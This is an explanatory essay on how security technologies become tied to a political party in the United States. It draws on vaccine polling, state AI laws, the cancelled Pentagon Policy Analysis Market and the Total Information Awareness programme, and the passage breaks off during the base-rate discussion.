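# How Security Technologies Acquire a Party Identity, and What Happens to Them

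## How a technology comes to belong to a political party

Partisan coding occurs when people come to see a tool, policy or institution as belonging to one political party, and then judge it according to their own party. In the United States, this has happened to some security and safety technologies but not others. Americans have fought for thirty years over encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, without dividing along party lines. Opinion on COVID-19 vaccines split between Democrats and Republicans almost as soon as the first doses arrived.

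The usual measure is the party gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of each party's voters or legislators who support something. In a January 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children, a gap of 51 points. At least eight in ten members of each party were confident that the polio and measles vaccines are safe for children.

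A technology is party-coded when the party label itself partly determines what people think of it. A gap in opinion between the parties can be a sign of coding, but it doesn't prove it. Members of two parties may differ over a scanner because they weigh privacy and safety differently, and they would still differ if nobody had told them where their party stood. The best evidence of coding is a change of opinion when the label changes and the tool stays the same.

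A technology can be fiercely controversial without dividing the parties. If half of each party wants a scanner, the country is evenly split, but the gap between the parties is zero. The gap is also tiny when both parties find a technology morally disgusting. If only 6% of one party and 4% of the other support a programme, that shared opposition will end it faster than most partisan campaigns would, because almost nobody will defend it.

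Taint by association is harder to tell apart from coding. It is the rejection of a tool because of the person, office or company linked to it rather than what the tool does. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) describes a case from Texas. The state's Republican governor, Rick Perry, ordered schoolchildren to have the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. Reporters then found that the manufacturer, Merck, had contributed to Perry's campaigns, and the legislature repealed the order before anyone had received a dose under it. A voter of either party could object to the contributions while thinking well of the vaccine. Taint can become coding when the tainted person is a party figure. A rough test is whether one party's members still reject the tool after that person has left and someone else is in charge. If they do, the tool itself has become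 coded.

What happens to a party-coded tool also varies. A government can end it, move the work to another office, sometimes a secret one, or keep the office but change what it does. A legislature can leave everything in place but deny it adequate funding. Sometimes the party that opposed a tool adopts it after winning the power to use it. Following these outcomes requires separating the work from the office that does it, because either can outlive the other.

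### How the label attaches

Few people have an opinion about a data-mining programme or a laboratory review board when they first hear of it. They cannot check the technical claims, so they turn to people who share their values. Kahan and Landrum regard this as the normal way for non-experts to find out what experts know. It mostly works, but it goes wrong when the people they trust take positions along party lines.

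An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure that tells followers which side to take. Suppose a well-known senator attacks the review board. The senator's supporters adopt the objection, and the other party's supporters, who distrust the senator, conclude that the board must be doing something right. Politicians on both sides then lose votes if they disagree with their party, so they repeat the cue and strengthen it.

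New and obscure subjects are probably the most likely to become partisan. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs*, a study of opinion during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that dislike of the other party politicised issues that had looked neutral but had little effect on views of issues that were already political. Attachment to one's own party did not show the same pattern, which suggests that animosity drives the process more than loyalty does.

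A party cue can come unintentionally from the topic an expert discusses, even if the expert avoids party politics. In the experiment reported in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, roughly 800 participants judged the politics of a fictional scientist, Dr Wilson. Changing the topic was enough to produce a modest shift in their judgments. They placed Wilson about half a point closer to the conservative end of a five-point scale when the topic was marijuana than when it was flu or severe weather.

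That inference makes sense because, over decades, voters come to associate issues such as racial justice or environmental regulation with one party and its known positions. A new tool that touches on one of these issues becomes part of the existing dispute.

People can also dislike a remedy so much that they begin to doubt the problem. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this idea in four studies, three on the environment and one on crime. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read the same scientific statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, paired with one of two policy responses. When the response was a carbon tax or other government regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for instance through green technology, 55% did. The Democrats' answers did not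 differ between the two versions, according to Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014). The crime study found the same effect among supporters of gun control, who played down the danger of violent break-ins when the argument they were given favoured looser gun laws.

Campbell and Kay claim only that solution aversion explains part of the Republicans' scepticism. The 33-point difference may reflect more than belief, because a participant who dislikes carbon taxes may reject the temperature figure to protest against the tax, without having changed any belief about the climate. The distinction may matter little to how a tool fares politically, because a legislator cannot tell such a protest from disbelief.

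Later work by the same group extends the effect from whether people believe in a problem to how important they think it is. In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) ran four experiments that paired issues with solutions typical of one ideological camp. The pairing polarised people's views of an issue's importance, both because some people liked the solution and because others disliked it. A belief that one party's gains must be the other's losses contributed to this polarisation. If an organisation that measures a danger usually presents its findings with a call for regulation, people who dislike regulation gain a reason to doubt the findings.

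### The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines

Laboratory experiments show that these mechanisms can operate, but it is harder to establish whether they determine what happens to a real product. The best-known attempt to do so is a comparison of two vaccines by Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, who gives the fullest account in his chapter with Landrum. Hepatitis B and HPV are both sexually transmitted viruses that cause cancer, and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended universal vaccination against each. States required the hepatitis B vaccine for school with hardly any argument, and coverage among young teenagers exceeded 90%. In the years after 2006, dozens of state legislatures considered requiring the HPV vaccine too, and all but one rejected the idea.

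Kahan and Landrum trace the difference to the route each product took. Normally a state's public-health board updates the school list under authority that the legislature has already delegated. Such boards attract little lobbying or press coverage, and parents first hear about a new vaccine from their own paediatrician. The hepatitis B vaccine went this way. Merck took its HPV vaccine, Gardasil, along another path:

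- It sought fast-track approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Only the risk of cervical cancer was grave enough to justify the speed, so the first approval covered females alone, and the press got a story about a sex-related shot for girls.
- It paid for a national campaign to have legislatures mandate the vaccine, and ran it through Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion.
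- It gave money to Perry, perhaps in the hope of winning over religious conservatives.

Merck may have hurried because GlaxoSmithKline was developing a rival vaccine. Kahan and Landrum argue that if Merck had waited, regulators would probably have approved its vaccine for both sexes within three years. Regulators did approve it for males in 2009.

In *Who fears the HPV vaccine, who doesn't, and why*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues report an experiment that supports part of this account. People who valued traditional gender roles and parental autonomy tended to see more risk than benefit in the vaccine, while people with egalitarian and collective values tended to see more benefit than risk. Balanced information widened this division. The researchers then attributed the arguments to fictional experts with recognisable values. The division grew when participants heard the argument they were inclined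 to accept from an expert who shared their values, and the opposing argument from an expert with opposite values. It disappeared when the expert who shared their values made the argument they were inclined to reject.

The comparison shows that schools can require a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer without a political fight, as happened with hepatitis B. It cannot show which of Merck's choices mattered, since the girls-only approval, the choice of lobbying partner, the payments and the use of legislatures all came together. The two vaccines were also less alike than the argument needs. Kahan and Landrum date the hepatitis B vaccine's approval to the late 1990s, but the CDC had recommended it for newborns since 1991, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn, Partisan Differences* (2025)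 notes. Most parents encounter the vaccine in the maternity ward, so it is less likely to make them think of teenage sex. The strongest evidence that the legislative route mattered is that groups on the religious right had publicly promised not to oppose the HPV vaccine as long as no legislature mandated it.

It is also unclear how much the HPV dispute tied the vaccine to a political party. The experiment measured cultural values, which overlap with party affiliation but are not the same as it, and the politician who went furthest in supporting the mandate was a Republican.

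Since then, a party gap has opened over the hepatitis B vaccine too. In 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed the members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and appointed new ones. That December the new committee voted 8–3 to stop recommending the hepatitis B shot for newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus (Montero, 2025, *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine*). Not all Republican leaders supported the vote. Senator Bill Cassidy, a liver doctor who chairs the Senate health committee, called it "a mistake" (Fortune, 2025). In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the change, and the earlier recommendation applies while the litigation continues (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence*).

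The Annenberg survey found that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans, counting independents who lean towards each party, would recommend the vaccine for a newborn in their household. KFF's poll the following month found that 85% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans were confident in its safety. The gaps were 25 and 24 points. Annenberg's interviews ended four days before the committee voted, so the vote cannot have created the gap. Kennedy's earlier criticism may have created it, or the quarrel over COVID-19 may have spread to other vaccines. The vaccine itself had not changed. The calm administrative route that Kahan and Landrum recommend had protected it for about three decades, but that protection depended on who appointed the committee.

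Democrats' trust in the CDC also fell. KFF found that 88% of Democrats trusted its vaccine information in September 2023 and 55% did in January 2026, compared with 43% of Republicans at that later date. Democrats may have been reacting to the people now in charge, which would be taint by association, or to the changed advice, which would be an ordinary judgement of the agency's work. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

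### Four partisan triggers

A new technology lacks the familiarity and settled procedure that vaccines had, so its supporters have more freedom to choose how it enters politics. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied this early period for artificial intelligence in American state legislatures, using a survey of legislators and case studies of five state laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They identify four partisan triggers: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, which stakeholders take part, and the policy area in which the issue ends up. Each can provoke or suppress a partisan reaction.

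Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial software shows how the definition of a problem affects support for regulation. The software estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, first presented it as a guard against racial bias and wanted proof that the software was free of it. Opponents replied that the bias did not exist or was speculative. Chaney then argued for transparency instead, the bill lost its bias requirement, and a legislature dominated by Republicans passed it unanimously. Industry support also helped, since Republican legislators tend to listen to business. Bail insurers, who lose business when courts release people without bail, wanted the regulation and took a central part in drafting the bill.

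A 2019 Illinois law required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. It passed with support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required employers that relied solely on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment had no enforcement provision, yet a small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. Because it also brought race into the debate, the change from requiring notice and consent to requiring reports cannot fully explain their opposition.

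Colorado offers the sharpest contrast. In 2021 it passed a law on discrimination by AI in insurance pricing, on a party-line vote. Insurance associations and chambers of commerce took one side, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups took the other, and no academic testified. A year later the state restricted facial recognition by police and schools. This law was stricter, but some Republicans voted for it. Six academics testified, all in favour, and only two witnesses opposed the bill. Jacobson and colleagues credit both the academics and the policy area. The bill's supporters kept it out of the usual fight over crime by joining policing to education, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". A subsystem is the established circle of officials, lobbies and stock arguments around a subject. The two bills differed in nearly every way, including whether they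 regulated private firms or public bodies, so comparing them cannot show how much the academics contributed.

For the survey, the researchers e-mailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. Of the respondents, 96% wanted careful management of AI, and 65% preferred to start regulating at once. There was no significant difference by party on these broad questions, but the parties differed on particular uses. The table gives the share of each party's legislators who thought the risks of a use outweighed its benefits.

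| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 points |
| Policing | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
| Automation of work | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 points |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 points |

The parties differ most on defence and policing, where they already had positions. Recommendation systems are an ordinary controversy, with each party split nearly in half.

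Two answers matter especially for bodies that test technology. Some 45% of the legislators would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no significant difference between the parties. Support for expanding the government's own capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. Agreement on the milder tools may also be weaker than it appears. Jacobson and colleagues suspect a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a notification rule as a first step and Republicans accept it to prevent further steps.

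The response rate was about 2%, and legislators who answer an e-mail about AI policy are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. About 43 respondents were Democrats and 84 were Republicans. With groups that small, chance can move a gap by about 18 points in either direction, so the large gaps are credible but the findings of "no difference" are weak. The survey was also conducted before ChatGPT was released, when few voters had a view on AI for a legislator to follow.

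States considered about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, but the case studies cover only enacted laws, which makes agreement between the parties look more common than it was. A bill that set off every trigger in a divided legislature would have failed, and so would not have been studied. Colorado's insurance law is in the sample because Democrats had the votes to pass it alone. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they do not claim that the four triggers hold outside AI. They also think the early openness is ending as lobbying becomes better organised and the parties settle on positions. They cite the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as one sign of this.

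## The Policy Analysis Market, a Pentagon prediction market cancelled in a day

The Policy Analysis Market was a planned online exchange where people would bet small sums on political and military events in the Middle East, so that the Pentagon could use the prices as forecasts. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the US military, began paying for the work in 2001. On 28 July 2003 two Democratic senators denounced the project at a press conference, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Politicians of both parties condemned the idea, and a Republican committee chairman announced the cancellation, so the episode was less partisan than the sequence of events suggests.

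### How a prediction market makes a forecast

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. When a contract costs 30 cents, anyone who thinks the event is more than 30% likely expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is less likely sells, which pushes it down. The price at which trading settles serves as the traders' estimate of the event's probability.

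By 2003 prediction markets had a good record of forecasting elections and sales. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) cites the Iowa Electronic Market, whose forecasts of American presidential elections beat the major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. An internal market at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, helped design the Pentagon's market, so he was not a neutral judge of the idea. Elections and printer sales are also easier to forecast than coups, because they recur on a schedule and many people know something about them.

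Markets on obscure questions have what Hanson calls the thin market problem. Suppose only one person knows that a general is plotting, and everyone else is aware that they lack information. Nobody sensible will bet against that person, so the market price never reflects what the person knows. Hanson's remedy was an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and accepts any trade. A sponsor has to fund it and should expect to lose money, in effect paying for information.

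### Eight countries and their combinations

DARPA issued its first call for proposals in May 2001. One of the two winning firms was Net Exchange, founded by a professor at the California Institute of Technology, which brought in Hanson and a colleague. According to Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, the team meant to forecast instability around the world but settled for the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit charged too much to judge what had happened in each country.

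The market would cover Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, American military activity and American financial involvement. They would also forecast a few broader measures, including US economic output, world trade, American military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism. Together, these forecasts required about a hundred basic markets.

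The designers cared most about combinations of events. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) reproduces an example from the project's website, with invented prices for two linked questions: whether Jordan's monarchy would be overthrown, and whether the Iraqi regime would still be in power after a month of war.

| | Iraqi regime still standing | Iraqi regime not standing | Total |
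|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy overthrown | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy survives | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The overall chance of an overthrow in this example is 35%. It rises to 60% if the Iraqi regime lasts the month (0.30 divided by 0.50) and drops to 10% if it does not. A military planner would learn more from the difference between those two figures than from the 35%. The same method could estimate the effect of an American decision, such as moving troops out of Saudi Arabia.

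The number of combinations grows quickly, and an ordinary exchange needs a buyer and a seller for each one. In Net Exchange's first trial, a dozen students traded for real money over a few days and made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". The team then ran laboratory experiments comparing two new trading mechanisms with traditional ones. Six traders had five minutes to price all 256 possible combinations of answers to eight yes-or-no questions, which takes 255 independent prices because the probabilities must add up to one. An automated market maker for combinations gave the most accurate prices.

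The experiment showed that a few people can price far more combinations than they could trade with one another. But experimenters control what each trader in a laboratory knows, so the result could not show whether members of the public knew anything useful about Jordan's stability.

### What a bet would have cost, and what a terrorist could have won

Hanson's market maker uses a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. For a yes-or-no question, the program counts the contracts it has sold on each side, *q*(yes) and *q*(no), and calculates

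C = b × ln(e^(*q*(yes)/b) + e^(*q*(no)/b)).

A trade costs the value of C after the trade minus its value before. The constant b sets the market's liquidity, so moving the price takes more money when b is larger.

Let b be $100. Before anyone trades, the price of each side is $0.50. To raise the "yes" price to $0.60, a trader has to buy about 40.5 contracts for a total of $22.31. If the event happens, the contracts pay about $40.55, a profit of $18.23. If it does not, the trader loses the $22.31. A trader who believes the chance is 60% expects to gain about $2 from this purchase, while one who believes it is 50% expects to lose about $2. Traders maximize their expected profit by moving the price to their own estimate of the probability.

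*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the operator's maximum loss as b times the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, if the market opens with no contracts sold. That implies a maximum of $69.31 here, however many people trade. The maximum is higher when a market opens at long odds and the unlikely event happens, reaching about $300 at an opening price of $0.05. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that covering every combination of the basic questions adds nothing to the sponsor's maximum expected cost, although the computing can become very hard.

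The real sums were also small. When the senators spoke, the team planned to start on 1 September with 100 testers, each given $100 to trade with. It had budgeted $50,000 for the market maker's losses and so limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. Even a tester who won every dollar in the system would have made no more than $60,000.

This largely answers the charge that terrorists could have financed themselves through the test. Looney adds that they already had better opportunities. American shares fell 4.9% after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so anyone with foreknowledge could have made much more by betting against the stock market. The rebuttal is weaker for the public version, which was to have at least 10,000 traders. More traders would have meant more money to win from losing bets, and a cap on each bet limits a plotter's winnings only if the operator can stop one person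 from opening many accounts.

Small stakes also made the forecasts cheap to manipulate. In the worked example, someone with no information could move the forecast by ten points for an average loss of about $2, which a foreign government trying to mislead the Pentagon could easily afford. Other traders can profit by pushing the price back, but only if they know it is wrong. Net Exchange took the danger seriously enough to begin laboratory work on price manipulation at the start of the project.

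### 28 and 29 July 2003

Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota presented the market as a case of government waste, as part of a joint project they had begun some months before. According to the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Dorgan called it "unbelievably stupid" and Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". Dorgan told reporters that registration would open in three days.

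Their evidence was the project's website, where a sample screen listed contracts on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of Jordan's king and a missile attack by North Korea. Hanson says that Net Exchange's president had put the Arafat and North Korea items in the faint background of the screen as colourful examples. The Jordanian monarchy was more prominent because it was also the subject of the site's worked example. Dorgan read aloud the site's line that trading "should prove engaging and may prove profitable".

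Wyden told one questioner, "We are basing today's statement on the Web site alone." When asked who would hold the traders' money, Dorgan did not know. The website was also out of date, or at least more ambitious than the team's current plan. It gave 1 October as the start of live trading, but uncertainty over funding had reduced the first stage to the 100 testers.

The market maker needed a public subsidy, so the Pentagon expected to lose money to successful bettors. Wyden said instead that losers would pay winners, as in any ordinary bet, and that the government would pay nobody. This was one of the senators' mistakes, and it helped the project because an accurate account would have given them a better argument against it.

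Hanson complains that in the day between the press conference and the cancellation, nobody from Congress asked the team whether the accusations were true or whether it could drop the offensive parts. DARPA "said nothing". But Wyden told reporters that he had earlier written to ask for details of the agency's research, including this programme, and had received no reply. Both accounts can be true, and DARPA neither explained the project when a hostile senator asked about it nor defended it in public afterwards.

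The next morning Senator John Warner of Virginia, the Republican chairman of the Senate's armed services committee, told a hearing that he had contacted the programme's director and that the Pentagon had agreed to end the programme, *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme* (Mark, 2003) reported that day. In Hanson's account, the secretary of defense announced the cancellation that morning. Either way, the cancellation took less than 24 hours and did not require a vote in Congress.

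### Whether the parties disagreed

The dispute had some features of a partisan fight. Two Democrats attacked a programme of a Republican administration. The official in charge was John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to Ronald Reagan, whose conviction for lying to Congress about the Iran-Contra affair had been overturned. Wyden was already fighting Poindexter's office over Total Information Awareness, a plan to search private records for terrorists, and treated the market as another example of the same problem.

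Neither party defended the market. CBS News' *Poindexter Quits Over Betting Flap* reported that politicians of both parties condemned it. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, yet the Senate had already voted to cut off the office's money over Total Information Awareness. Newspapers far from Washington were hostile too. The bibliography of *Learning from Terrorism Markets* (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004) includes an editorial in Georgia's *Augusta Chronicle* headed "A brainless scheme" and one in the *Santa Fe New Mexican* that invoked Dr. Strangelove. The market's defenders were mostly economists and columnists.

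The politicians' actions in those two days fit shared moral disgust much better than partisan coding. On ideology alone, the project should have appealed to Republicans, because it applied free-market thinking to a government monopoly. Campbell and Kay later found that Republicans accepted a climate forecast more readily when the remedy relied on markets. But the thought of profiting from an assassination seems to have mattered more than ideology in this case. No poll or separate vote on the market measured the party gap, and a longer dispute might have opened one.

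A more serious possibility is that the market was tainted by its association with Poindexter. An unnamed defence official told AFP that Poindexter's past had made it too difficult to get a dispassionate hearing for unorthodox ideas (*Poindexter to resign*, 2003). Senator Dorgan denied this in *Senators Want Poindexter's Shop Closed* (2003): "The issue wasn't Poindexter. The issue was preposterous ideas." Wyden had been less categorical, telling reporters that the choice of Poindexter "raised the bar" on privacy.

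DARPA issued the original call for proposals before Admiral Poindexter arrived, as Nextgov's *Poindexter leaving DARPA* (2003) notes, and later placed the project in his office. That decision probably hurt the market, because it exposed the project to a funding dispute about surveillance and to a senator who was already searching the office's website for problems. But the Arafat contract would have been hard to defend under any director.

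Sources disagree about when Poindexter left. Hanson's archive dates his resignation to the day after the cancellation, which would be 30 July. AFP reported on 31 July only that he had decided to go and expected to offer his resignation within a few weeks. His letter is dated 12 August, according to beSpacific's *Resignation Letter of John M. Poindexter*, and the resignation took effect on 29 August. In the letter, he said that press conferences and the media had distorted the project, but admitted that a contractor had made this possible with "extremely bad examples that had not been approved". Congress closed the whole office in late September, according to the *New York Times* report quoted by EFF (2003).

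### How good the critics' case was

Hanson says the senators falsely accused the team of planning bets on individual terrorist attacks. But Meirowitz and Tucker, two political scientists at Princeton, describe a system for betting on political events "including terrorist attacks". The plans lay somewhere between the two descriptions. Traders would have forecast total Western casualties from terrorism, and Looney notes that assassinations were not officially on the list of likely markets. But the senators had good reason to read the project as they did, because the public examples included an assassination, and in May 2003 DARPA itself had described the wider research programme to Congress in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel.

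The objection to anonymity was also fair. The website said that anyone could join by choosing a user name and depositing money, and that DARPA would have no access to traders' identities or funds. An informant might well want that assurance before trading against a dangerous regime. Wyden pointed out that anonymity would also hide a terrorist, but conceded that some other body might hold the names. A commenter on Econlib, writing as "dsquared", later objected that the site consisted of five simple web pages, with no sign of clearing arrangements, rules of conduct or a procedure for disputes. Hanson replied that the team had tested prototype software and had made good progress on the rest.

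Looney, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, rejects most of the other objections because they concern contracts the market would not have offered. One of these objections deserves more credit than he gives it. Suppose the price of a contract on a friendly leader's assassination jumps. The government sends more bodyguards, the attack becomes less likely, and the people who foresaw it lose their money. Traders who expect this will not buy, so the warning never appears. The problem applies to any forecast that leads officials to prevent the event, including forecasts of unrest. Conditional contracts can help by letting traders bet separately on what will happen if the government acts and what will happen if it does not.

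Looney is more critical of DARPA's faith in markets. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, shares in the company that had made the faulty part soon fell much further than those of the other contractors, months before an official panel identified the cause. When *Columbia* was lost in 2003, shares in the same company, which made the booster rockets, fell by nearly the same percentage, but suspicion soon moved to foam insulation on another company's fuel tank. Traders may simply have remembered the previous accident. Looney concludes that the Policy Analysis Market would have worked best on general economic and political conditions, and much less well on the immediate threats that mattered most to national security.

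The objection that holds up best concerns diplomacy, not accuracy. Dorgan asked how the king of Jordan, a consistent ally, would feel on learning that the Pentagon was taking bets on his overthrow. Deleting a few examples would not have solved this, because the market's ordinary business included publishing, under the Pentagon's name, quarterly prices on the political stability of Jordan, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, all friendly governments. Intelligence agencies routinely make such estimates but keep them secret.

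The team had considered running markets inside government agencies. Hanson says it chose a public market because the law made it difficult for agencies to pay one another based on the outcome of a bet, and because no single agency was interested enough to collaborate. The choice had the same effect as Merck's decision to take its HPV vaccine to the legislatures, in that people first encountered each as a political scandal.

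### Hanson's study of the press

Hanson later tested whether better-informed journalists had covered the project more favourably. According to Econlib (2005), independent raters scored 396 pieces of coverage on a seven-point scale from least to most favourable. Hanson compared the scores with six signs that a writer was well informed, and all six were associated with more favourable coverage: the piece mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge, appeared longer after the scandal, was longer, was news rather than opinion, ran in a more prestigious publication, and ran in one that came out less often. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in the blog post *terrorism futures*, a 2,000-word news article that mentioned an insider and appeared in a prestigious monthly a hundred days after the scandal would be expected to be solidly favourable.

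The pattern helps show how the first story spread, but it is weak evidence that the market was a good idea, and Hanson had an interest in showing that it was. Most people with first-hand knowledge had built the market or paid for it, so an article that mentioned one of them would probably carry their side. Writers who returned to the subject months later may have done so because they thought the press had been unfair. Another Econlib commenter, Bob Knaus, offered the blunter explanation that "it takes time to develop a rationale for a bad idea."

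### Forecasting without bets, and bets without the Pentagon

Looney predicted that some version of the market would return in restricted form, perhaps with government analysts as the main traders. Within a decade the intelligence agencies were paying for public forecasting on a larger scale than DARPA had planned to test. In 2011 their research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), opened a tournament in which research teams competed to forecast world events.

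Hanson's own university took part. Its market, DAGGRE, ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 300 users a month and about a hundred questions on foreign events open at a time (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013, *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*). It paid users for taking part, but not for accurate forecasts. IARPA also funded a successor, SciCast, which was to cover about a thousand questions on science and technology without paying its users. Both used combinatorial markets, the technique at the centre of the cancelled project.

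A rival team, the Good Judgment Project, won the tournament. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and grouped the small share who forecast best into teams. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate from one year to the next, and giving their estimates extra weight produced much better forecasts than a simple average of the crowd. So a government could get good forecasts of foreign events from ordinary people without asking anyone to bet.

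The tournaments preserved crowd forecasting without the features that had caused the scandal. Nobody stood to profit from a death, and neither Poindexter nor the old office was involved. Because all of these features changed at once, the tournaments cannot show which had mattered most in 2003, but they make it unlikely that politicians had objected to crowd forecasting itself.

Betting on war came back separately, as a business. In 2003 Hanson thought that anti-gambling laws were the main barrier to real-money prediction markets. By 2026 people were betting on military strikes through Polymarket, a commercial prediction market. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions* reports that 12 new accounts made $330,000 by betting on the first airstrike in Iran, more than five times all the money in the planned 2003 test.

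The evidence that those bettors had inside knowledge is circumstantial, but another case has reached the courts. In February 2026 Israeli prosecutors charged an army reservist and a civilian with serious security offences, alleging that they used classified information to bet on the timing of Israeli strikes against Iran. The bets anticipated four military developments and made $150,000.

These cases give some support to Wyden and Dorgan's fears about insiders and anonymous accounts, though the suspects in the Israeli case allegedly exploited their own side's secrets and were not terrorists betting on an attack. The cases also show a danger that hardly came up in 2003. Prediction markets reward people for revealing what they know, so when traders know their own army's plans, a public price can reveal those plans to the enemy, and a more accurate market reveals more. Looney's proposal for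 a closed market among government analysts would have avoided much of this risk. Cancelling the Pentagon's project did not, because private companies could build their own markets, with much larger stakes and without DARPA's limits on bet size.

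## Total Information Awareness, ended in public and continued in secret

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a Pentagon research programme that aimed to search many databases at once for patterns that might reveal a planned terrorist attack. DARPA opened an office for it in January 2002, which later also housed the Policy Analysis Market. In September 2003, after criticism from both parties, a Republican Congress passed a law that closed the office and ended the programme's funding, but let intelligence agencies continue parts of the work under a classified budget.

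### Sixteen projects and a prototype

On 11 September 2001 John Poindexter was designing early-warning systems for a DARPA contractor. The hijackers had bought plane tickets by credit card, phoned associates and taken flying lessons, and Poindexter thought software could find traces like these among millions of innocent transactions. That October he pitched "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism" to DARPA's director, who offered to fund it if Poindexter returned to government to run it. *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (Harris, 2006) reports that Poindexter originally planned to keep the programme classified, but that running it in public helped attract new ideas.

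The system would have drawn on government files, such as visa applications and arrest records, and on private ones, such as credit card purchases and car rentals. The office managed sixteen projects. The table uses the grouping from *Total Information Awareness Programs* (2003), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators.

| Type of project | Examples | Budget request for 2003 |
|---|---|---|
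| Data mining and analysis | Linking people, places and events; joining databases; recognising people by face or gait; detecting disease outbreaks | $53.0 million |
| Tools for decision makers | War games; software for teams of analysts; the TIA prototype itself | $39.5 million |
| Machine translation | Translating foreign broadcasts, calls and documents | $35.5 million |
| Protecting the Pentagon's information | Network security; detecting misinformation | $9.5 million |
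| Total | | $137.5 million |

Officials and critics quoted very different costs. The Pentagon's head of acquisition cited $10 million for 2003, which covered only the work of joining the projects into one prototype. The office's full budget for 2001 to 2003 was $317 million.

One project, Genisys Privacy Protection, aimed to let analysts search for patterns without seeing whose records they were searching. Its 2003 budget was $3.9 million, less than 3% of the office's total. *Tinker, Tailor, Miner, Spy* (Harris and Naftali, 2006) describes a "privacy appliance" that researchers at the Palo Alto Research Center worked on. The device would have removed names, addresses and other identifiers from the data. If a pattern suggested a planned attack, the government could have asked a judge for a warrant to reveal the identities behind those records. A permanent log would have recorded any misuse.

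### Why an accurate detector flags mostly innocent people

The main technical objection was that terrorists are extremely rare. Suppose a share *p* of the people in a database are terrorists, and the software flags a share *h* of the terrorists and a share *f* of everyone else. The proportion of flagged people who really are terrorists is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If a population of 300 million included 5,000 terrorists, software that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of innocent people would flag 4,950 terrorists and about 3 million innocent people. About one flagged person in 600 would be a terrorist. The figure of 5,000 came from an FBI estimate that the government later dismissed as too high. With 500 terrorists, the proportion would fall to about one in 6,000.

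DARPA replied that it would not search everyone in this way. Analysts would start from templates based on past attacks and captured documents, then apply several techniques in sequence. The table shows how much this could help, along with two examples from the Congressional Research Service.

| Case | Records or people searched | Wrongdoers present | Wrongdoers flagged | Innocent cases flagged | Cases to check per wrongdoer found |
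|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud trial (Congressional Research Service) | 500,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 | 2.6 |
| Terrorists in a narrowed database (Congressional Research Service) | 1 million | 5,000 | 1,500 | 298,500 | 200 |
| Whole population, one test | 300 million | 5,000 | 4,950 | 2,999,950 | 607 |
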